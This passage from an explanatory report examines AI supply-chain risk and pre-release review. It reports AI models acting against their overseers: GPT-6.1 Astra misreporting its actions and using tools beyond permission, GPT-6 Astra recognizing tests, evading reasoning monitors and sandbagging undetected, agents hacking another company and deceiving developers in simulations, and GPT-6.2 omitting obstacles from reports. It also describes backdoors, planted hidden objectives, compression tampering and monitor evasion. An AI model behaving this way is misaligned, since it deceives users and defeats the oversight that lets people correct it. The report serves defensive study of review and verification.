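The government could have made a stronger case on this last point. Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty in small models, and auditors who didn't know whom it served did not find it through conversation alone. But that evidence would count equally against every supplier's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

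The department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington could review that designation. Before hearing the case, the court asked whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered", according to the law firm Jones Walker. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

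Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the court's reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that this requires no bad motive. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read "manipulate" more narrowly because it appears beside words such as "sabotage", and she thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

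The two courts largely agree about the technology. They applied different laws, and the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They disagree about the department's motive. The appeals court found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

The majority is right that a supplier can change a model's behaviour through training and that a customer can't stay on an old version forever. But every supplier of AI models has this power, so the power alone isn't evidence that one of them is more dangerous than the others. Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence that it would secretly sabotage a model, because the company stated its limits openly and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

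A supplier's choices can obstruct a customer's work even without sabotage. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem. An operator in this position needs to test each new version itself. It would be safer with a contract that lets it keep the old version for a while and a second supplier whose model it has already tested.

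On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary where Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

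## Review before release

A reviewer can stop a harmful update only if she sees it before users do. CrowdStrike tested its configuration files less carefully than its code, and somebody at xAI bypassed the review process to change Grok's prompt. Companies therefore need to decide in advance which changes require a review and how thorough each review should be.

### What sets off a review

A size threshold is the easiest rule to apply, because engineers know how much computing power they have used. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models use one to decide when a company that modifies another company's model takes on the legal duties of a model provider. As a rough guide, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. But the amount of training is a poor predictor of how much behaviour will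 change. Training on ten short conversations was enough to make GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most of the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues sent it, and the 11 lines added to Grok's prompt changed its behaviour without any training.

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a system for financial institutions that uses a list of change types, which can catch small edits. A program scans each agent's configuration on a fixed schedule and whenever somebody edits it. The program records the model and its version, the tools, the other agents it depends on, and a checksum of the system prompt. A new model version from the supplier can change the agent's status automatically, and an agent without a valid status cannot run. The riskiest agents have to pass the most tests, including attempts to mislead them with injected text, while the least risky need only a check of their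 outputs. In a simulation with 17 agents, when one agent failed a test, the system blocked the six agents that depended on it and left the other ten running.

The program detects new models by querying the supplier's API, so it would miss a change that the supplier makes without renaming the model. A list also covers only the types of change that its writers thought to include. For example, xAI's list of events that may call for a new evaluation includes an updated model but not an edited prompt.

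US law on medical devices allows a third approach, a plan approved in advance. A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, it has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new submission. Under the FDA's guidance for AI software, last reissued in August 2025, the plan should include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

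Suppose a company sells software that finds strokes in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, as long as each new version finds at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. Teaching the software to find tumours would be outside the plan. A company may also get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing device, but the law requires it to compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, not with one the manufacturer later changed under a plan. This rule guards against the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues simulated.

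The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in advance do not count. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

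This definition is hard to apply because a provider often can't know whether an update affects compliance until it has tested the update. If it tests only the updates it already suspects, it will miss the unintended effects that matter most for value drift. It makes more sense to run a set of automatic tests after every version change, and to start a full review if a result falls outside the planned range or the type of change is on the list. For an agent, the plan should also name the dispositions that must stay the same, because a reviewer who is told only about the intended improvements has no reason to check anything else.

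### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and by the next day the update had reached all users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, as well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour, usually called sycophancy, is more serious than a warm tone because some people ask ChatGPT for advice about their mental health or relationships.

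OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers usually test many small training adjustments separately, then combine them in a single model. In this update, the adjustments included fresher data, better use of the model's memory of users, and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

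For example, suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, and two new adjustments each add 2 points. With either adjustment alone, the answer still loses 1 point and training discourages flattery, but with both, it gains 1 point and training strengthens flattery. Engineers who tested the adjustments only one at a time would miss the problem.

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations of its abilities and behaviour. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and invented facts, which it used mainly to track progress. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time.

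OpenAI then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Their approval was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model had just been rewarded for the same ratings in training. Learning to please people at the expense of honesty would therefore have improved its results in the trial.

The expert testers were a more independent check. They spend a lot of time talking to each new model before release, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' vague unease against good metrics and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

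The decision was less careless than it looks in hindsight. Experienced testers can probably find something odd in most new models, and a company that stopped every time they did would release very little. But the company could have asked the testers for examples and delayed the release by a few days to build a test from them. Showing the old and new versions fifty business plans with obvious flaws might well have revealed the problem.

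OpenAI decided within days to return to the previous version. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to its reviews and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle updates from then on.

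### The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, and planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. On 28 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped the October release, the company confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

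GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse in two respects. According to the Journal's account, quoted in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), it was not always honest about its actions. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was, however, less lazy than its predecessor. Pearl concludes that the model was simply a faulty product and had not gone rogue.

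*OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that developers have to find the right line between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. Suppose somebody asks an agent to renew a software licence and the company's payment card has expired. A lazy agent gives up, a good one asks what to do, and an overeager one uses another employee's card that it finds in a shared folder. Training an agent to keep trying could easily make it overeager. Jain's remark suggests, but doesn't establish, that something like this happened to GPT-6.1 Astra. It also doesn't explain the model's dishonesty, unless the model was hiding shortcuts that it had learned to take.

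In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then paused some of its training for two weeks, isolated its training machines better and raised the alignment standards its models had to meet. By September, a model had to pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff could use it, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). Deception could now stop a release, whereas in 2025 OpenAI had mostly just tracked it.

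The tests had also become more realistic. In one, an automatic reviewer has just blocked an action the model tried to take in an office task. The model passes if it stops or looks for a safer way, and fails if it tries a similar command or exploits a badly configured reviewer. In another, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, and GPT-6 Astra was flagged for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour about half as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Smaller updates get published reviews too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an October update to two existing models, includes tests of whether the models deceive users.

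The decision therefore looks like review working as OpenAI had promised after the GPT-4o update. But outsiders don't know how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a rival had been about to overtake it. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, approved of the decision but said the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm (Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, considers whether the decision was a publicity stunt, but notes that investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models and that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic.

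OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November makes the standard even harder to infer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The omissions resemble the dishonesty for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1, though they may have been much milder. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but nobody outside the company can check them without knowing what standard it applied.

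A model can also pass a second review without really improving. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the cause (Science Media Centre). OpenAI said it would keep building on the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra. A reviewer of the next version should therefore use some tests the developers have not seen.

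### What a clean test result proves

As with the million test sessions considered earlier, a clean result only limits how often a new version does harm. If the probability of a harmful run is *p*, then *n* independent runs are all harmless with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a reviewer sees no harm in *n* independent runs, the upper limit on the rate of harmful runs, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n* for large *n*. At that rate, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* runs would be about 5 per cent. For 3,000 runs the limit is 0.1 per cent, or up to 10,000 harmful runs a day for an agent that runs 10 million times a day.

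The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But to be confident of fewer than one harmful run a day, the reviewer would need 30 million clean test runs, or three days of the agent's traffic. A single failure among the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent. Comparing two versions takes even more runs, as Kaplan's figures for the minimum detectable drift show.

The runs also have to be independent. If the reviewer writes 100 requests and runs each 30 times, she has 3,000 runs but only 100 situations. Some failures depend almost entirely on the situation, so an agent fails every time on certain requests and never on others. For these failures, the limit is about 3 per cent of situations rather than 0.1 per cent.

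A reviewer can learn much more from the same number of runs by testing the situations that worry her most. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves a payment to an unfamiliar account. A random sample of 3,000 sessions would contain about three of these payments, too few to show much about how the agent handles them. If she instead runs 3,000 different tests of such payments and sees no failures, the agent probably mishandles at most 0.1 per cent of them. Bad payments would then occur in at most one session in a million, or 10 a day. That limit is a thousand times lower than the one she would get from 3,000 random sessions with no failures.

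None of this works against a hidden trigger, because the limit holds only for requests like those in the test. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every request, and the reviewer can't choose test situations that would reveal it because she doesn't know what to look for.

### Models that recognize tests

A model without a backdoor can cause a similar problem if it can tell a test from real work, an ability developers call evaluation awareness. It might behave well when it notices signs of a test, such as an invented company name or a suspiciously convenient password, and less well otherwise.

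Suppose it recognizes a share *s* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests say anything about its ordinary behaviour, so the reviewer's limit rises from 3/*n* to

3/[*n*(1 − *s*)].

If the model recognizes 90 per cent of 3,000 tests, a clean result provides only as much evidence as 300 ordinary runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If it recognizes all of them, the result sets no limit. The reviewer usually doesn't know what share of the tests the model recognizes, and the model's reasoning may not reveal it.

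When Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, evaluated GPT-6 Astra, the model recognized tests so often that Apollo concluded its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about its alignment, according to the AI newsletter Transformer. The model was also less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. When OpenAI's testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI's overall alignment tests did find the model less likely to break safety rules, and the company stresses that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had asked for the bad behaviour.

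The trend continued with the next release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes findings from OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

When a model knows it is being tested, its bad behaviour can also be harder to interpret. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations, where the model attacked open-source software without permission. It created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. The model often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, so it may have been treating the exercise as a game. But it also attacked targets it had described as real. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's team for such tests,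 still found the behaviour concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain (Jackson).

Replaying real tasks, as OpenAI did with its coding work, makes it harder for a model to recognize a test. But replayed tasks cover only what people asked an earlier version to do, and emergencies are rare among them.

### Looking beyond the answers

If a model's answers are inconclusive, a reviewer can examine how the model produced them. In a blind audit, one group of researchers plants an objective in a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the programs that score answers during training. The model had learned about these errors, most of them fictional, from invented documents. One supposed error was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the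 model would add chocolate where it did not belong. Further training taught it not to admit its objective.

Four teams then investigated the model for up to three days. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the same task to an AI agent. It succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts, or 42 per cent when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

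The later audits in which Lamerton and Roger's auditors missed a planted loyalty fit this pattern, because those auditors also had to rely on conversation. Access to the weights or the training data seems to matter more than clever questioning, which is a problem for customers, who normally have neither. The auditors in all these cases also knew from the start that there might be something to find. A reviewer of a routine update has less reason to spend three days looking, and she cannot know when she has looked hard enough.

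A reviewer can compare an updated model with the old version by running the same text through both and subtracting one version's internal activity from the other's. Whatever the two versions share largely cancels out, leaving mostly the effects of the update. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with models fine-tuned on a single subject. They averaged the difference over the first few tokens of unrelated text, amplified it greatly, and added it to the model's activity as it wrote. The model then produced text much like its fine-tuning data, so someone who had never seen the data could guess its subject.

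But mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data made the trace much weaker. Real updates combine many kinds of data and several intended improvements, so a harmful change could be a small part of a large difference. The subtraction also makes little sense if the new version has a different architecture or comes from a separate pre-training run. The method is therefore most promising for frequent small updates of the same model.

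Other tools translate a model's internal activity into text. Researchers train a second model to take this activity as input and describe it or answer questions about it, such as whether the first model represents its situation as a test. A reviewer can use such a tool without a theory of how the first model works. However, the second model may produce text that is plausible but wrong, and for most internal activity there is no correct translation to compare it with.

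In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team. He reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translation into text was making good progress and the company already ran monitors based on it in production. The team did not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, reviewers can investigate when a translation is worrying, but they should still run other tests when it is reassuring.

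### Who can block a release

The simplest safeguard is to require a second person's approval, which would have made the xz and axios attacks harder. Narayanan and Nagaraj apply this rule to the review process itself. The business unit that owns an agent rates how much harm the agent could do, and the chief risk officer or a deputy has to countersign the rating, so the unit can't choose a low one to avoid the stricter tests.

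A second approver adds less protection against honest mistakes when both approvers rely on the same test results. If two people each independently miss one bad update in five, both will miss only one in 25. If they rely on the same results, both may still miss nearly one in five. Many people saw the evidence on the GPT-4o update, and those who made the decision approved it because the numbers were favourable.

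It also matters whether a reviewer can block a release or only advise against it. In April 2025 OpenAI's expert testers could say that a model felt off, but someone else weighed their opinion against the user trials. Under a stronger rule, a specific concern from a tester would automatically stop the release until a named person answered it in writing. This would delay releases, including updates that fix other safety problems, so the rule needs a time limit and someone not responsible for the launch date who can settle disputes.

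Outside evaluators face less pressure from the company and may ask different questions. In OpenAI's own test, which placed tempting targets near a very hard hacking task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the targets in 56 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. The AI Security Institute ran different simulations and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both results may be correct, because a model can learn to respect one kind of boundary and not another, so a reviewer who saw only one result would be misled.

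These evaluators could report their findings, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. Jackson praises the company for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but considers it reckless to leave such decisions to a business that loses money when it delays. Even if OpenAI continues to act responsibly, its competitors may not. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. Barez also wants independent oversight, but he worries that AI companies could capture the regulation for their own benefit.

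Governments already have some influence over model releases. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company first released that model only to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. A regulator could hardly examine every prompt edit, or several new versions a day from a company such as Cursor. It could more realistically approve a plan for routine changes, as the FDA does, and examine major new models itself.

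Customers can refuse an update even if they can't stop its release. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that they write down how the model must behave in their product, then group their test requests by type of risk and run each request several times. They would refuse or review any update that falls below the required score in any group. For a coding assistant, the example requirements are a pass rate above 95 per cent for database code, perfect formatting of structured output and no security violations. Separate scores prevent an improvement in one group from hiding a decline in another.

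The researchers tried this by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 requests and three to five runs of each. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output changed more. For instance, Sonnet 4 wrote one function in JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information. Most of these faults would break a program but aren't evidence about the model's values. A customer can test dispositions the same way, though. The travel site could require in its tests that the assistant ask before booking a non-refundable fare.

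One function that Sonnet 4 had written correctly failed a test for safe encoding the next day. The researchers took this as a sign that the supplier had made an unannounced change, but with so few runs, chance is at least as good an explanation. Five clean runs of a request are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition, and a requirement of no violations can be too strict or too weak. If a site can tolerate one violation in 1,000 runs, a version with exactly that rate still has a 63 per cent chance of failing a 1,000-run test that allows none.

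A customer also needs to stay on the old version while testing the new one, so the travel site should use a dated snapshot of the model rather than a name that can be switched to a newer version.

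## What signed records can prove about a model

After the travel site tests and approves a model, it still needs to know that the same model is answering its customers. This is easiest to check when the site has the weights. Suppose it hires a contractor to fine-tune an open-weight model on 5,000 of its best conversations. The contractor delivers a 16-gigabyte file, the site tests it, and a cloud company runs it.

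### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash, often 256 bits long. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different hash. The site can record the hash of the file it tested and ask the cloud company to compute it again.

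Checking a model once on delivery is not enough, because an insider could swap the file later. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, mention an intern who sabotaged models at the technology company ByteDance, and they would ideally check a model before every use. Hashing a model for each check takes time. GPT2-XL, a small model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, and at that rate a model a thousand times larger would take about seven hours. To speed this up, Gan and Ghodsi compute the hash on the graphics chip (GPU) that will run the model. Their program can cut the weights into blocks, hash many blocks at the same time, then hash the results in pairs until one hash is left. It was up to 269 times as fast as the ordinary method.

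A hash doesn't show where a file came from. An attacker who can replace the file on the contractor's website can also replace the hash printed next to it. The contractor therefore signs the hash with a private key that only it holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, a model's publisher signs a list of the hashes of all the released files. The Sigstore service ties such signatures to the account the signer logged in with, so customers don't have to keep track of keys.

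People at the site now know that the contractor signed this file, but they don't yet know what went into the model. A validly signed file can still be malicious, as when SolarWinds unknowingly signed a software update that contained a backdoor.

### Provenance and public logs

A provenance record links the hash of the finished model to the hashes of its inputs, such as the base model, the 5,000 conversations and the training code. Several formats exist, and they record different things. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) and *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describe the main ones.

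| Format | What it would record about the site's model |
|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | The hashes of the delivered files and the contractor's signature |
| SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) provenance | The system that ran the training, its settings and its inputs |
| in-toto | A signed statement for each step, checked against rules about who may do which step and in what order |
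| AI bill of materials | A list of the base model, datasets, software libraries and configuration |

Suppose the contractor's employees test the model on Tuesday, and on Wednesday one of them secretly fine-tunes it again. With in-toto, the hash in Tuesday's test statement would not match the hash of the delivered file, and the site could refuse it. But if the contractor itself adds 50 conversations to the training data and leaves them out of the record, every signature is still valid, because signing a record doesn't check that whoever or whatever wrote it did so accurately.

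Someone could also use a genuine key to sign a second file. For example, a thief who has stolen the contractor's key could prepare a special model for the travel site alone, and the signature would pass. A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that people can add entries to, but nobody can quietly remove them. If the site accepts only files with an entry in the log, the thief has to add one there, and the contractor can notice a signature it never made. The log doesn't prevent the first use of the bad file, and it helps only if someone reads it.

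### Attesting what is running

The site has checked its file, but the cloud company could still load another one. A trusted execution environment is secure hardware that isolates a program even from the machine's operating system. The hardware hashes the program and signs a statement about it, which a remote customer can check before sending any data. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a customer of current Intel and NVIDIA hardware gets one statement about the software on the processor and another about the GPU. The GPU releases its encryption keys only after the checks succeed. If the attested program loads only weights with the right hash, the site can tell which model is answering.

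The site then has to trust the chips' makers. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such hardware by observing side effects such as timing, so the protection is strong but not perfect.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for a phone, uses attestation and a public log. Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software image of every production build and list it in a tamper-proof log. A user's device sends data only to servers that can "cryptographically attest to running publicly listed software". Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds that the company's own engineers must not be able to bypass the privacy guarantees, even during an outage, or extend their access by loading more software while a server is running.

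Apple can still change the software, but not secretly, because phones won't send data to a server running an unlisted build. An AI supplier could apply the same rule to its system prompts. The employee who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 would then have had to publish the edit before any user's app accepted it. Outsiders would still have had to read the edit and object, and until they did, the bot would have used it to answer people on X.

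### Prototypes for attested training

None of this stops the contractor from leaving 50 conversations out of its record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a platform do the training instead of the contractor. An engineer submits a model, a dataset and settings but can't run her own code on the platform. The platform trains the model, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials. In the researchers' tests, it reliably detected unauthorized changes to these files and added very little to the running time.

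The prototype handles only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, TensorFlow, so it could not fine-tune the travel site's language model. Everyone also has to trust whoever runs the platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform. Spoczynski and colleagues rely on secure hardware instead, and tested their system on two fine-tuning jobs with fairly small language models.

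Running a large training job entirely inside secure hardware is often impractical, as *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains, because most secure hardware now available is in ordinary processors, not GPUs. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore separates training from checking. The provider divides a fine-tuning run into blocks, stores the model's state at each boundary, and sends the client a hash of each state as the run proceeds. The client can later pick some blocks and have secure hardware recompute them. If the provider trained on something else in one of those blocks, the result won't match.

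Random checks are good at catching large frauds and poor at catching small ones. If the provider cheated in *m* of *N* blocks and the client recomputes *k* of them, the chance of catching it is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ᵐ.

If the client recomputes 100 of 1,000 blocks, it would almost certainly catch a provider that skipped half the training to save money. It would catch one that cheated in ten blocks about 65 per cent of the time, and one that cheated in a single block only 10 per cent of the time. A single block can still do a lot of harm, as Qi and colleagues' ten conversations did.

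A customer also needs a rule for what to do with these records. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a gate that every outside model, dataset or software package must pass before it enters a company's trusted systems. The contractor would attach signed claims about the training (such as the data, code and settings) and the release (such as the file format, any embedded code and the permissions the model needs). The gate checks this evidence, scans the files, and allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, the gate quarantines a model that lacks a signer's identity and comes in a format that can run hidden code while it loads. The model stays in quarantine until someone repackages it or supplies the missing evidence.

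The paper sets out a position and a plan for experiments but has no results yet. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a subtle backdoor could go undetected, because a scan of the files doesn't show how the model behaves.

### What a complete chain proves

If every record is present and accurate, the records prove to the site that the approved process, applied to the listed inputs, made exactly this model, and that the cloud company is running it. They don't show whether that process gave the model good values.

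Signed records can accurately describe training that makes a model behave badly, as OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o illustrates. OpenAI had chosen the data and reward signals itself, so complete records would have described the training accurately and every signature would have been valid. Koch argues more generally that evidence should count only towards the properties its source can establish, and that listing a system's components in a bill of materials does not establish that the system meets its requirements.

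Evidence about a model's values has to come from tests and from studying its internals, but signed records make that evidence more useful. A test report that includes the model's hash identifies the exact file tested, and attestation lets a customer confirm that this file is the one in use. If the model later turns out to have drifted, investigators can look up in the records which datasets went into it and which other models wrote some of the examples.

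### Models compressed after signing

People often run a different file from the one the developer signed. To fit a model on a laptop, someone, usually a third party, first compresses it, for example by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. The developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed file, and the third party's signature shows only who made the file, not whether it is a faithful copy of the original.

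Anyone could settle this by compressing the original again and comparing hashes. Software developers do the same with programs and call it a reproducible build. Over 96 per cent of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux, pass this test. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular compressed format. Of the 198 they could assess, none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly.

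The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198, but nobody had recorded the environment in which the compression ran. Computers can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one step and round once, or in two steps and round twice. The results differ slightly, occasionally by enough to change how the program scales a whole block of weights. The file format has no field for such settings, so the score of zero was partly inevitable.

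Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They got one exact match using only what the publisher had disclosed. After they worked out the rounding setting and the publisher's unstated recipe for which parts of the model to compress more heavily, seven of the eight matched on one common type of processor. One compiler setting, which is not yet the default, made the main compressed formats identical on both types of machine they tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

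When honest copies of a model differ slightly, an attacker can hide tampering among the differences. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could randomly place up to about two million small edits without exceeding the variation that Liu and Tsai saw between honest copies. In a targeted attack, they slightly changed the numbers that represent a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of their statistical checks detected the change, but an exact comparison of hashes would have.

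Even an exact comparison cannot detect an attack already present in the original model. Earlier researchers had built models that behave well at full precision but badly after compression. Compressing such a model triggers the attack even if nobody tampers with the process. The site should therefore test the compressed file it will run.

### Identity tests through an API

Most customers never get a model's weights. They send requests to an API, sometimes through a relay, which is a proxy that offers many suppliers' models. A relay can save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model.

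Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this with five prompts that ask a model to choose from a short list of, say, numbers, letters or colours. Even when models are supposed to choose at random, they pick some options more often than others, and the frequencies differ between models. One model might pick 7 in 60 per cent of its answers and another in 35 per cent. The researchers collect 1,000 answers to each prompt from a source they trust, usually the developer's own API, and keep the counts as a fingerprint. Later they collect 50 answers to each prompt from the relay. A chi-squared test measures how unlikely the difference between the two sets of counts would be if the same model had produced both. They combine the five results so that one very revealing prompt can outweigh four uninformative ones.

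With 16 models, there are 240 ways to claim one and serve another. For the four claimed models that the researchers examined most closely, the test was right more than 99.5 per cent of the time and cost less than five cents. That accuracy figure is less informative about false alarms. Only one in 16 of the comparisons involved the genuine model, so a false alarm rate of up to 8 per cent would be consistent with it. The test is designed to have a 5 per cent false alarm rate, so a site that ran it every day on an unchanged model should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

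The test also reacts to changes in settings. GPT-6 Sol failed it every time after large changes to its instructions, such as a new persona, although the model was the same. The site therefore can't conclude from a failed test that the weights are different, though it may well want to know about a changed system prompt. A dishonest relay could also pass the test by learning to recognize the five prompts and sending only those to the genuine model.

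The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* can detect much smaller changes, often as small as a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices. But the method needs the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. On OpenRouter, a large service that relays requests to model providers, only 23 per cent of the endpoints that responded provided them.

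*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a test that needs only the text. The researchers look for prompts to which two different first words are almost equally probable. At a temperature of zero the software always picks the most probable word, so when two words tie, tiny rounding differences decide between them and the answer varies. Almost any change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same word every time. With one prompt and three answers, an unchanged model with a perfect tie would still give the same word all three times in a quarter of tests (2 × ½³), so the researchers combine five prompts. When they compared models before and after a single step of fine-tuning, the changed model got the higher score about 87 per cent of the time.

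They then watched 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One supplier, Together AI, had explained one of these changes in its public changelog. The company had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to an entirely different one with twice as many parameters.

These tests have one advantage over asking a model about its values. Planting a backdoor changes the weights, so a customer might detect the change without knowing the trigger. But a harmless update would give the same signal, so she would have to retest the model to find out what had changed.

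### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

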